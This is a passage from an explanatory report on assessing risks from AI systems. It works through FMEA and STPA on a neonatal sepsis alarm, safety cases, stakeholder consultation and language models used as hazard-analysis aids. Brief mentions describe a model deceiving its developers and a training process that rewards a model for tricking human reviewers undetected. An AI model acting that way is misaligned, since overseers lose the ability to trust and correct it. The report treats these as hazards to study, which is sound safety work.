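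| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Most of the developers' remaining risks concerned discrimination and toxic content (44%) or technical failures and limitations (37%). Developers can observe most of these by testing the model, whereas malicious use depends on what other people do with it. One card, for a model that generates video, listed "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. Fraudsters have used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, but a reader could not tell from that card who might lose money or how. Rao and colleagues therefore want every risk description to specify at least the situation in which the harm could occur.

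The percentages should be compared with some caution, because a list of risks counts how often people mention a type of harm, while the incident database counts events. A careful developer might mention fraud only once, so it would make up a small share of the list. The incidents come from news reports, which cover sudden and striking events more than slow ones. Rao and colleagues also used a language model to sort the entries, and its labels matched the human ones 83% of the time when they tested it on the researchers' list. The gap between 10% and 13% for misinformation could easily be an artefact, but the gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use is less likely to be one. The cards are now more than two years old, and developers may have improved them since.

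The AI Incident Database includes the care-management algorithm. Its entry, *New York Insurance Regulator to Probe Optum Algorithm for Racial Bias* (2019), is a news story about regulators responding to the published study. An individual patient could hardly have noticed the bias, and harms of this kind may stay out of the news until researchers look for them.

### Safety cases for frontier models

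Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have started to borrow a more thorough method, the safety case, from industries such as nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed and finds that they focus on the model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In established practice, engineers first define the system and its setting and identify the hazards, then keep the argument up to date from the start of development until the system is retired.

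Feakins and colleagues compare AI systems with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to use because its manufacturers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of injury, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. In their view, proposed safety cases for AI rely too heavily on tests that found nothing wrong just before release. They acknowledge that some work on safety cases briefly discusses earlier stages of development.

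Starting from capabilities makes sense because if a model cannot help anyone design a weapon, reviewers can rule out that harm in every setting without predicting who will use the model. This reasoning fails once the model acquires the capability, and it never applied to harms that require no unusual capability. The care-management algorithm, for example, caused harm only by predicting medical bills.

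Some proposals also cover only catastrophes, which one proposal defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault in a model becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level, and who decides. Their own worked example lists two hazardous events: a model's weapons-related capabilities and its deception of its developers. Both describe the model, so an assessor would still have to work out who was exposed to it and how they might be harmed.

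### Objections

Many engineers would rightly say that good review in their field already starts from hazards. Aerospace engineers created system safety in the 1950s for intercontinental missiles, as Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. A technical team that starts with the people a system could hurt, and follows the consequences beyond the machine, is assessing risk to people, whatever it calls the work. The distinction matters because much AI testing does not start with those people. A hazard review would also have missed the problem with the care-management algorithm if it had looked only for malfunctions, because the software did not malfunction.

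Social harms such as discrimination can be assessed rigorously, even though they can seem vague. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, expressed "under-serves Black patients" as an equation and tested it with hospital records. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which Dobbe also discusses, the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. An assessor could have counted those families and their debts, and could have asked beforehand what a false accusation would do to a household.

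This objection is partly right, because there is no single correct measure of health, let alone of dignity, and whoever chooses the measure influences the result. But designers can sometimes prevent a harm without measuring it. Dobbe suggests that the Dutch authorities could have ruled out unjustified accusations by giving families a proper way to contest them, which would not have required estimating how many accusations would be unjustified.

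Assessing risk to people still requires technical tests. Nobody can estimate how often the sepsis system will fail an infant without measuring how often the model misses infections. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias only because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health. Tests can also help a team choose what to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method its developers tried on the care-management data. With records from 1,024 patients, AEquity could identify which of three outcomes (total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions) produced the least bias. Someone still had to suggest that costs might be the wrong outcome and supply the alternatives.

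### What rigour requires

An assessment of risk to people can be done carelessly, so it needs its own standards. It should begin by stating what it covers. Khlaaf proposes borrowing the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. The sepsis model's domain would include infants born at 32 weeks or earlier whose heart rate and oxygen saturation the hospital records every minute, so a baby born at 36 weeks would fall outside it. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, so each intended use needs its own assessment.

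Assessors also have to decide how much of a system's surroundings to include. Dobbe recommends including conditions that could lead to accidents and that the designers have some control over. For the sepsis system, this would include the alarm's design and clinicians' training. A team could make its results look better by leaving the clinicians out, so it should give reasons for whatever it excludes.

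Within that boundary, coverage has to be systematic. Khlaaf sets out categories such as users, data, interfaces and protected characteristics, and requires assessors to consider each one even if it seems harmless. In STPA, assessors examine every point where one part of the system controls another. Neither approach can guarantee complete coverage, but either is better than a meeting where people list whatever worries them, because a team is unlikely to worry about something as ordinary as a cost prediction.

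Other people must be able to follow the reasoning from each hazard to the evidence about it and the decision taken. Engineers commonly keep a hazard log for this purpose, recording each hazard and what the team has done about it. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed safety case for AI because it offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence supports that claim. A reader who doubted the claim would not know which step to challenge.

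Estimates of probability also need evidence, and this is the weakest part of current practice. Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities for AI an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. One of Khlaaf's examples rates the likelihood of harmful bias in a language model as "occasional", meaning between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. In the part of the EU's grid for consumer products where a tenfold change in probability offsets one step in severity, that hundredfold range would equal two steps in severity. An assessor who has no better evidence should report the range instead of picking a convenient figure within it.

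Two competent teams assessing the same system separately should reach similar conclusions and be able to explain any differences. Agreement is a useful check on subjective scores, but it can also mean that everyone has made the same mistake. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms for predicting patients' needs, including the one in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Patients or other people from outside the field might have questioned that choice.

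The organisation should set its criteria for acceptable risk before it sees the results, because a team that has spent two years on a product will be tempted to accept whatever risk remains. After release, someone has to compare the assessment with what happened to people. For the sepsis system, this means comparing deaths and lasting injuries among infants on wards with and without the alarm, as well as tracking the model's accuracy. The assessors should write down beforehand how many missed infections and unnecessary blood tests they expect, so that the hospital can later tell whether those estimates were wrong.

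## Finding hazards by analysing failures and control

A team using Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) looks for hazards by starting with the parts of a system, while a team using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses it wants to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them.

### FMEA step by step

An FMEA can cover a whole product, a single component or a process such as training a model. Rismani and colleagues set out seven steps in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*:

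1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. Identify the failure modes, which are the ways each function or step could go wrong.
3. Work out the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how likely it is to occur from 1 to 10.
5. List the controls that could reveal the failure and give a detection score from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN).
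7. Recommend actions, giving priority to the failures with the highest RPNs.

The detection score is easy to get backwards. A higher score usually means that a failure is harder to detect, as in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025). A report on radiotherapy, *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), likewise scores the likelihood that a failure will remain undetected. Rismani and colleagues word it the other way, so that a failure scores higher the more likely someone is to detect it. A failure that nobody would notice would then score 1, which would push it down the list.

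The table shows two failures of the sepsis warning system, scored on the usual scale. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the hospital in Utrecht.

| | Missed infection | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Alert clinicians to sepsis | Alert clinicians to sepsis |
| Failure mode | No alarm for an infant who has sepsis | An alarm for an infant who does not |
| Effect | Late treatment, possibly death | An unnecessary blood test |
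| Severity | 9 | 3 |
| Possible cause | A pattern of heart rate that was rare in the training data | A loose sensor |
| Occurrence | 2 | 6 |
| Control | Clinicians' own observation of the infant | A clinician's examination before the test |
| Detection | 4 | 4 |
| RPN | 9 × 2 × 4 = 72 | 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 |

A team that followed the ranking would give these failures equal priority, although one could kill an infant and the other would usually cause only a needle prick and the loss of a little blood.

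The tie is misleading because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. The PTCOG report describes its scores as ordinal judgements by experts rather than measurements of physical risk. If the team relabelled the severity scale so that 3 stayed the same and 9 became 90, the order of the harms would not change, but the missed infection would have an RPN of 720 and the false alarm would still have 72.

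Occurrence has the same problem. If each step up the scale meant a failure happened twice as often, a score of 6 would mean it happened 16 times as often as a score of 2, but the multiplication treats it as three times as often. An RPN of 72 can come from 24 combinations of scores. One of them is severity 1, occurrence 8 and detection 9, which describes a frequent, trivial fault that hardly anyone notices.

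The equal detection scores are also doubtful. A false alarm prompts a clinician to examine the infant, but a missed infection triggers no alarm. If the team raised the detection score for missed infections from 4 to 7, the RPN would rise from 72 to 126. A modest change of opinion about one score would then decide which problem the team worked on first.

A team can still use the table if it reviews every failure that could kill or permanently injure someone, whatever its RPN. Most of the table's value comes from the first five steps, which make people consider loose sensors, lost network connections and silent loudspeakers one at a time.

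### Taking the sepsis system through STPA

Unlike FMEA, STPA does not score likelihood. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues adapted STPA for AI as a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The sepsis system is one of the cases they used to develop it.

#### Losses and hazards

The analysts begin with the losses. Rismani and colleagues list an infant's death or injury, damage to the physician's reputation, wasted time, and the loss of patients' privacy. A team doing an FMEA of the alarm might miss the loss of privacy, because the alarm can work perfectly while the database behind it exposes an infant's records.

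Next they set system boundaries, each of which encloses a part of the system that someone can control. Rismani and colleagues compare this to a company repairing a roof, which can put a fence around the edge of that roof but not around the neighbour's. They drew three boundaries for the sepsis system:

- collecting and processing the data
- developing and evaluating the model, and integrating it with other software
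- using the system on the ward

A boundary around the model alone would be less useful, because developers do not control what it learns.

The analysts then identify hazards within each boundary, such as uninterpretable output during development or a misdiagnosis on the ward, and link them to the losses.

#### Control structure

The second step is to draw a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions about a process. It acts on the process through control actions and receives feedback from it. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process and may be wrong. For example, a clinician's belief that an infant is healthy is part of their process model.

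The following is a simplified control structure for illustration.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The model | Choose the inputs; set the alarm threshold | Test results, reports of missed infections |
| Hospital management | The clinicians' work | Set rules for responding to alarms | Incident reports |
| Clinicians | The infant's care | Order blood tests; give antibiotics | Alarms, monitor readings, laboratory results, their own observations |

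In the data part of the PHASE analysis, all the controllers are people or teams, and the dataset is what they control. A drawing like this can reveal missing feedback. In all three of their cases, Rismani and colleagues found teams working on different parts of a system with no feedback between them. If the ward never reports missed infections to the developers, for example, the developers cannot tell that the alarm threshold is too high.

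To make the drawing, the analysts must also find out how much freedom the clinicians have. If clinicians can ignore an alarm, it is feedback and they remain in control, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the system controls part of their work. A false alarm would then lead to a blood test even when an experienced clinician could see that the infant was well. That rule makes the same software more dangerous, and testing the model would not reveal the difference.

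#### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analysts work out when each control action could lead to a hazard. STPA has four standard prompts for this, applied here to the clinician's actions.

| Prompt | Example on the ward |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take the action | The clinician orders no blood test for an infant who has sepsis, because no alarm has sounded |
| The controller takes the action when it is unsafe | The clinician orders a test for a healthy infant after a false alarm |
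| The controller takes the action too early, too late or in the wrong order | The clinician gives antibiotics before taking blood, which can hide the bacteria from the laboratory |
| The controller stops the action too soon or continues it too long | The clinician ends a course of antibiotics after one negative result, although the infection persists |

A full description names the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the circumstances and the hazard. The entry "no blood test" would be too vague, because most infants on the ward do not need one at any given moment. Omitting the test is unsafe only when the infant has sepsis.

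Rismani and colleagues found three main types of unsafe control action in AI systems. The first results from a malfunction, such as a wrong alarm that misleads a physician. The second results from poor design decisions or misuse, and the third from poor communication, such as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before launch.

In one of the design decisions, the data processing team could choose input variables that already contain information about clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. For example, one input might record whether a clinician had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria. This would be an excellent predictor of sepsis in past records, because clinicians order the test when they think an infant is infected. The model would learn to recognise the clinician's suspicion. It would score well on those records, but on the ward it would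 tend to sound the alarm only after the clinician had acted.

No part of such a system has failed, since the database supplied the correct value, the model learned a real pattern, and the test score was accurate. A team doing an FMEA could find the problem if someone thought to list "unsuitable variable" as a failure mode. In STPA, the choice of variables is a control action, so analysts have to consider how it could be wrong.

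#### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain why someone would take an unsafe action. The reason may be missing feedback, a faulty component, or a controller's incorrect model of the process.

Rismani and colleagues give the example of a physician who does not understand an alarm and responds wrongly. The alarm may have been correct. Suppose it sounded because an infant's heart rate had become unusually steady, but the screen showed only a high likelihood of sepsis. A physician who saw normal readings at that moment might blame a loose sensor and replace it. Training might help, but the physician would still lack the information the model had used.

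The unsuitable variable could plausibly arise because the data processing team does not know how the ward produces its records. A column of dates looks the same whether a machine fills it in every hour or a nurse fills it in when worried. The team would need a clinician to explain the difference, and if the project has no arrangement for asking one, the mistake could remain in the model for years.

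#### Two design requirements

These scenarios lead to requirements that someone can check:

1. **The developers must make the screen show which change in the infant's readings did most to raise the alarm.** Before the hospital relies on the system, clinicians who did not help to build it must be able to say, from the screen alone, why an alarm sounded and what to check next.
2. **The data processing team must exclude any variable that depends on a clinician already suspecting an infection.** For every input, a clinician from the ward must confirm how and when staff record it. The developers must test the model using only data from before the first recorded sign of suspicion.

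The first requirement is easier to meet because the model uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so the developers can see which inputs raised the total most. They would still have to test whether this information helps clinicians make better decisions. The second requirement matters less while the model relies on heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the hospital records every minute whether or not anyone is worried. It would matter much more if the developers later added nursing notes or laboratory results.

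### What the PHASE study can show

Rismani and colleagues based PHASE on case studies of the sepsis system, an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses without human involvement, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The three systems use very different kinds of model, yet the four steps of STPA needed only small changes to fit them. This is good evidence that people with the right training can apply STPA to AI.

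The study is much weaker evidence that the method finds the hazards that matter. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors, whose backgrounds include systems engineering and control theory, reviewed them. No second team analysed the same systems with FMEA or ordinary brainstorming, so the researchers could not compare what each approach found or missed. They also did not follow the systems into use to see whether the predicted problems occurred.

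The amount of information varied too. For the image generators, the lead author interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15. For the sepsis system, the main sources were the published paper about the model and one preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist. The researchers checked their findings with experts and against the literature, but a longer study on the ward might have found hazards that neither source mentioned, such as a habit of silencing alarms during feeding.

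PHASE is meant for people without training in system safety, and only four graduate students tested an early draft. The PHASE paper acknowledges that a proper analysis takes time and expertise, and that a poor one could give false assurance. It also notes that STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which represents joint decisions and social influence poorly. For example, if two clinicians discuss an infant at the bedside and decide together, a diagram that puts one above the other does not describe their relationship well.

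### Practitioners' first impressions and later use

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with the example of a new surgical technique. They spent about five minutes explaining each method and then about ten minutes discussing it with the participants.

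Participants liked the structure that both methods offered. Their own practice varied between teams, and some found FMEA similar to exercises they already used. But several noticed that FMEA gives no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. Others pointed out that the step on effects does not specify whether to consider the interests of the company, the users or society. Scoring was also difficult. One research scientist said of future social risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

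Participants liked STPA because it begins with the people affected and what they could lose. But it was less familiar and seemed to need more cooperation between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it. A product manager said both methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need a new type of employee. Product teams earned credit for launching products, and risk assessment could delay a launch.

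These interviews are more than four years old and recorded first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. Four of the six companies were large multinationals. The study shows why practitioners might hesitate to adopt the methods, but not how well either method would have worked for them.

Later publications suggest that adoption outside traditional safety-critical industries has been slow. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that developers of machine learning products rarely adopt FMEA or STPA, and that most studies outside fields such as automated driving only discuss how the methods might be used. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) urges AI companies to name their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks. It recommends that companies without a method start with a small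 trial, with one or two people analysing a single threat and comparing their results with the hazards the company already knew. Someone who already works in system safety could learn enough in a few weeks.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still describes the use of established risk management for the most advanced AI as comparatively limited. None of these publications surveys what companies do internally, so actual use may be wider. Car makers are much further ahead, because their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, includes a hazard analysis at the concept stage. Engineers rate how severe each hazardous event could be, how often people are exposed to it, and how well those people could control it.

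### The dispute over FMEA

Khlaaf argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI because engineers developed it for hardware that fails at random. Hardware parts wear out at measurable rates. If a type of sensor fails about once in 10,000 hours of use, a ward with 20 cots running constantly can expect 17 or 18 failures a year. The hospital can base an occurrence score on that figure and keep enough spares.

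Software fails differently, because a programming or design error has a definite cause and stays in every copy until someone changes the design. An input variable that encodes clinicians' suspicion would distort the model's estimates for every infant from the first day. Such a mistake has no measured failure rate, so a team that gave it an occurrence score of 2 would only be guessing how likely they were to have made it. Khlaaf also raises the older objection that a method built around single components misses hazards arising from the system as a whole. Khlaaf thinks machine learning makes both problems worse because models are so large and their behaviour is so hard to predict.

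Ziosi and colleagues raise a related concern about classical methods in general. Engineers developed these methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour, but the most advanced AI models serve many purposes and their parts interact in complex ways. Some of the practitioners interviewed in 2022 had this difficulty. A research scientist said that a large model's functions are spread through it without clear boundaries, which makes even the first step of an FMEA hard.

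Defenders of FMEA reply that it still makes people think systematically. Another research scientist in the interviews called it "a really useful framework" for explicitly defining failure modes, their causes and their remedies. A team can also enter a design fault in the table. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give the example of a training process that rewards a model for tricking its human reviewers. They score the likelihood of detection as extremely low, since a successful deception is not obvious. But someone must have already thought of the fault to enter it, and nobody has the data to calculate how often it occurs.

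The disagreement over FMEA and STPA is limited. Khlaaf accepts FMEA for hardware components if it forms part of a wider framework, and considers methods such as STPA necessary for studying how subsystems interact. Touzet and colleagues note that analysts of complex systems often combine techniques, and participants in the 2022 interviews saw FMEA and STPA as complementary.

On the neonatal ward, a team could use FMEA for the sensors, the network connection and the loudspeaker, and STPA for the choice of data, the hospital's rules and the clinicians' decisions. The results of each analysis would help with the other. For example, if FMEA showed that sensors often came loose and caused false alarms, the team would need to find out for the STPA what clinicians do after several false alarms in one night.

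Khlaaf's argument is therefore strong against using FMEA as the only method, and stronger against treating an RPN as a measurement of risk from AI. It does not show that examining the parts one by one is useless. Even using both methods leaves some questions open. For example, Rismani and colleagues mention software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make this software slightly safer without showing whether anyone should build it.

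### Cutting the cost with language models

Both methods take a lot of work, especially STPA. The simplified ward structure above has five control actions, and applying four prompts to each gives 20 cases to consider. A real hospital would have many more. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do some of the work.

Early tests of language models in hazard analysis were small and used models that are now long out of date. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) tested a model on a simple water heater, and two analysts experienced in STPA judged its answers. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) asked ChatGPT about 38 control actions, three times each. ChatGPT correctly identified more unsafe control actions with general prompts than with prompts written specifically for STPA, but the STPA prompts produced more relevant answers.

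#### A hiking app

Hong and colleagues proposed letting a language model do much of a modified STPA while people make the important judgements. They tried this with GPT-4o on an app that recommends hiking trails. The analysis covered 20 stakeholders and 145 possible losses, and listed 1,159 hazards that could lead to those losses. With help from the model, the researchers merged these hazards into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

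The method needs few resources, so a small team can consider groups it might otherwise ignore, such as local businesses near a trail. But someone then has to decide which of the 50 hazards deserve attention. The researchers selected three to develop further: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and users' inability to withdraw consent. Their published examples also included the app recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could get a hiker killed, but they did not develop that one. A team assessing a real system would need to start with the worst outcome, but the researchers were only demonstrating a method.

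The later steps were more convincing. The researchers had planned a dashboard to monitor the app, and the analysis made them realise that an operator might not check it regularly or might start ignoring its notifications. They responded by planning automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones, and monthly meetings with the operator. The study shows that the process takes few resources and can produce useful ideas, but it does not show how many serious hazards the process misses, because the researchers did not compare the results with those of human analysts.

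#### Analysing the analysis tool

A language model that helps with a safety analysis can introduce hazards, for example by citing a standard that does not exist. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA and applies STPA to the tool itself. In the tool, ordinary software creates a slot for each combination of controller, control action and prompt, and the language model has to fill the slot or explain why it does not apply. The model cannot skip a case without explanation, but it can still fill a slot badly.

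Their analysis of such tools found hazards including unrecorded calls to the model and reports sent out with errors. They turned the results into eight rules for running the tool and combined these with 21 rules for writing an analysis, such as not inventing standards. Then they gave the tool a description of itself and checked its analysis for the same rules. The stronger pair of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, covered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight operating rules. A weaker pair covered 12 writing rules and three operating rules.

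This test is less independent than it sounds, because the models had all 29 rules in their instructions. But they weren't simply repeating them. The operating rules almost never appeared when the same instructions were used for an automatic emergency brake. In one run without any rules, the weaker pair still covered six of the eight, more than it did with the full set.

The 21 writing rules improved the tool's answers to 20 requests that the researchers designed to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average grade rose from 1.03 without the rules to 1.85 with them.

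The average number of unsafe control actions identified depended heavily on the model, ranging from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4 across three conventional systems, including a medical infusion pump. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the longer lists contain more real hazards or more padding, because safety engineers have not yet scored the same analyses. Newer models would probably do better on their tests, but the tests would still not reveal a hazard that both the model and the researchers had missed.

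#### Comparisons with people

A few studies do compare language models with human analysts, though on narrower tasks. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) tested whether a model would link hazards to losses as the experts who wrote the STPA handbook did, using 75 hazard-loss pairs from five systems. For a nuclear power plant, with 16 pairs, the model found every link in the handbook, and 78.6% of the links it proposed (11 of 14) were in the handbook. The researchers believe that some of the extra links in their tests were real ones that the experts had overlooked. However, the model was given the losses and hazards, and identifying those is the harder part of the work.

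*Beyond Words* (2024) compared models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families with human experts on risk analysis for mission-critical systems, without using STPA. All the models found a larger share of the relevant risks than the experts did. The models took 13.6 minutes on average and the two experts took 179.5. Reviewing an analysis took a person about 38 more minutes. If a person reviews only the models' analyses, the models are about three and a half times as fast as the experts overall, rather than 13 times.

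For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), researchers asked 12 safety and security experts about a risk assessment written by Llama 2, an older model. Six said they would not trust it, and none rated it trustworthy. The review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) concludes that language models speed up writing an FMEA but estimate severity, occurrence and detection inconsistently. Small differences in those scores can change the order in which a team tackles its problems, as the tie at 72 shows.

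Larger comparisons are becoming possible. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models against hazard analyses from the car industry, including their ratings for severity, exposure and controllability. Such a benchmark can measure how closely a model matches professional work, but it would lower a model's score for finding a real hazard that the engineers had missed.

For the sepsis system, a language model could quickly draft the 20 cases, with possible reasons for each, and a general warning against variables that encode clinicians' suspicion. But someone would have to ask the nurses on this ward whether they record a particular value every hour or only when an infant worries them, because the model could not determine this from a description of the software.

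## Finding harms by consulting people and past incidents

FMEA and STPA depend on what the analysts already know. For example, a team that has never spent a night on a neonatal ward may not think of a nurse who silences an alarm during feeding.

Adding more experts helps only up to a point. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2026), in *ECHO*, point out that experts' biases may narrow the range of harms they consider, while laypeople may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. Some harms appear only after release. Rowe and colleagues' examples are harms that build up over long periods or arise when people use a tool in creative or malicious ways.

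Teams may also not look very hard for harms. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed meetings at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce "responsible AI" (RAI) practices. When they asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught the staff to associate such concerns only with race and gender, so they overlooked privacy and safety. The gap between the risks on developers' model cards and the incidents on record suggests that such oversights are common.

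A team can fill the gaps by consulting the people its system would affect, imagining how things could go wrong, and studying what has already gone wrong elsewhere.

### Consulting the people affected

Tantalaki and colleagues distinguish active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive stakeholders, who are affected by it without contributing to it. Passive stakeholders are easy to forget because they don't attend project meetings. In the case of the sepsis system, the passive stakeholders are the infants and their parents. Clinicians are active stakeholders, but the physicians who helped with the design cannot represent every nurse who will respond to the alarm at night.

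People can contribute most when asked about their own experience. A nurse can describe what happens in the hour after a false alarm. A parent whose child has had sepsis can say what they noticed first and whether anyone listened. Neither can estimate how often the model misses infections. Asking parents whether they approve of AI in neonatal care would produce opinions that the developers could hardly turn into design requirements.

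#### Short scenarios and a grid

ECHO is a method for asking more specific questions. It starts with a bias that could enter while a team builds or uses a system, and turns it into a vignette, a short hypothetical scenario set in one field. Participants then say which harms could follow and who could suffer them. The researchers collect the answers in an "ethical matrix" with a row for each group of people and a column for each bias.

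For the sepsis system, one vignette might describe an infant with a heart defect whose infection doesn't trigger an alarm because the training records included few such infants. Another might describe a ward that has started using the alarm instead of regular checks. The answers below are invented for illustration.

| | Few infants with heart defects in the records | Staff use the alarm in place of regular checks |
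|---|---|---|
| Infants | Missed infections in this group | Late treatment when no alarm sounds |
| Parents | False reassurance about their child | Less contact with nurses who know the child |
| Nurses | Blame for a missed infection | Loss of practice in spotting early signs |

Someone who started from the model's error rate would probably not think of the entry in the bottom right cell. Tantalaki and colleagues tried the method on disease diagnosis and hiring, and the harms people linked to a bias varied with the setting. The matrix contains only what people consider plausible, so the developers would still need to find out whether nurses do lose practice.

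#### Timing and power

Tantalaki and colleagues note that as development advances, teams commit resources and have fewer opportunities to make fundamental changes. If the hospital consults parents before the developers set the alarm threshold, the parents can influence how many unnecessary blood tests infants undergo for each infection caught early. If it waits until a week before launch, they might influence only the wording of a leaflet. People consulted early have nothing to try out, so the team should ask again once it has a prototype.

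Participants also need to know what power they have. The hospital might promise only to listen, or it might have to answer every concern in writing. It could give a parents' representative a seat on the body that accepts the remaining risk, with the right to delay the launch until a particular test is done. A full veto is harder to justify, because a few recruited parents may not speak for the others, and a delay could harm infants whose infections the alarm would have caught. A written answer to every concern seems a reasonable minimum, since it takes little effort and lets outsiders judge the hospital's reasons.

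#### People who speak for others

Infants cannot take part, so they need proxies, whose interests may not match theirs. A frightened parent might want a blood test after every alarm, but the infant feels the needle and loses the blood. The parents who come to a meeting are also more likely to live nearby, speak the language well and have a child who survived.

An association for parents of preterm babies could reach more families, but it may have its own policies or receive money from manufacturers. The team could ask its representative how many families they have spoken to recently and what those families disagree about. The team could also invite a second proxy with different priorities, such as a nurse who specialises in infants' pain.

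Some researchers use language models to simulate people who are missing from the consultation. This costs little, and simulating a parent might bring up a question that the team had not considered. But Tantalaki and colleagues warn that language models alone cannot capture people's lived experience, so the team would have to check the simulated parent's answers with someone who has sat beside an incubator on this ward.

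#### Consultation for show

Critics object that organisations consult people mainly to look responsible. Nahar and colleagues saw something similar with written assessments when one team at the organisation they studied filled in its responsible AI templates afterwards, only to show clients that it had complied. A hospital could easily hold a meeting for parents for the same reason.

The objection is strongest when the design is already final or when the organisers invite only supporters. Consulting people for show may be worse than not consulting them, because it wastes their time and lets the provider claim their approval. An outsider can check for this by comparing the design before and after the consultation and reading the team's reasons for rejecting particular concerns. A single consultation that changes nothing is weak evidence that it was for show, since the design may have been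 good, but a provider that has held ten without changing anything should explain why.

Even a sincere consultation misses harms that people cannot see, such as the bias in the care-management algorithm.

### Imagining harms with stories

It is hard to say how an unbuilt system might hurt someone. A story makes the question more concrete, and language models can write one for almost any product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two forerunners of the current tools. AHA! (2023) uses language models to generate examples of how a planned system might harm different groups of people. While a developer builds a prototype, Farsight (2024) finds reports of past incidents that resemble the developer's prompt to the model. It also lets the developer explore and edit a generated list of uses, stakeholders and harms.

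#### Stories about healthcare products

A team that lets a language model list the harms may stop thinking about them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, therefore used a model to write stories and asked people to identify the harms. The model role-plays the people around a planned product, simulates what happens, and condenses the events into about five sentences. In one story, a system called DeepHeart rates a construction worker at high risk of diabetes because of his low step count and raised resting heart rate. He explains that his work is strenuous, but the doctor trusts the system and orders unnecessary tests.

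The researchers randomly assigned 45 participants, mostly with technical backgrounds, to three groups of 15. After a tutorial, each participant described at least two good and two bad uses of a health product, such as an app that infers stress from a video of someone's face. One group did this without reading any stories. The second group first read one story in which the product helped someone and one in which it did harm. The third group also joined a discussion of about 15 minutes with AI characters who played experts. The researchers then sorted the harms using the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues.

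| Group | Harms named | Types of harm | Share in the three commonest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stories | 62 | 7 | 79% |
| Stories only | 69 | 10 | 61% |
| Stories and discussion | 68 | 17 | 43% |

The three most common types of harm in every group were damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The stories changed which kinds of harm people named but barely changed how many. For example, only the discussion group mentioned cultural harms or economic loss.

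Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of answers that fall under each type of harm. H is 0 if all the answers are of one type, and rises as they spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. These values are easier to compare as 2 to the power of H, the number of equally common types that would produce the same H. For the three conditions, this is about 5, 8 and 13 types.

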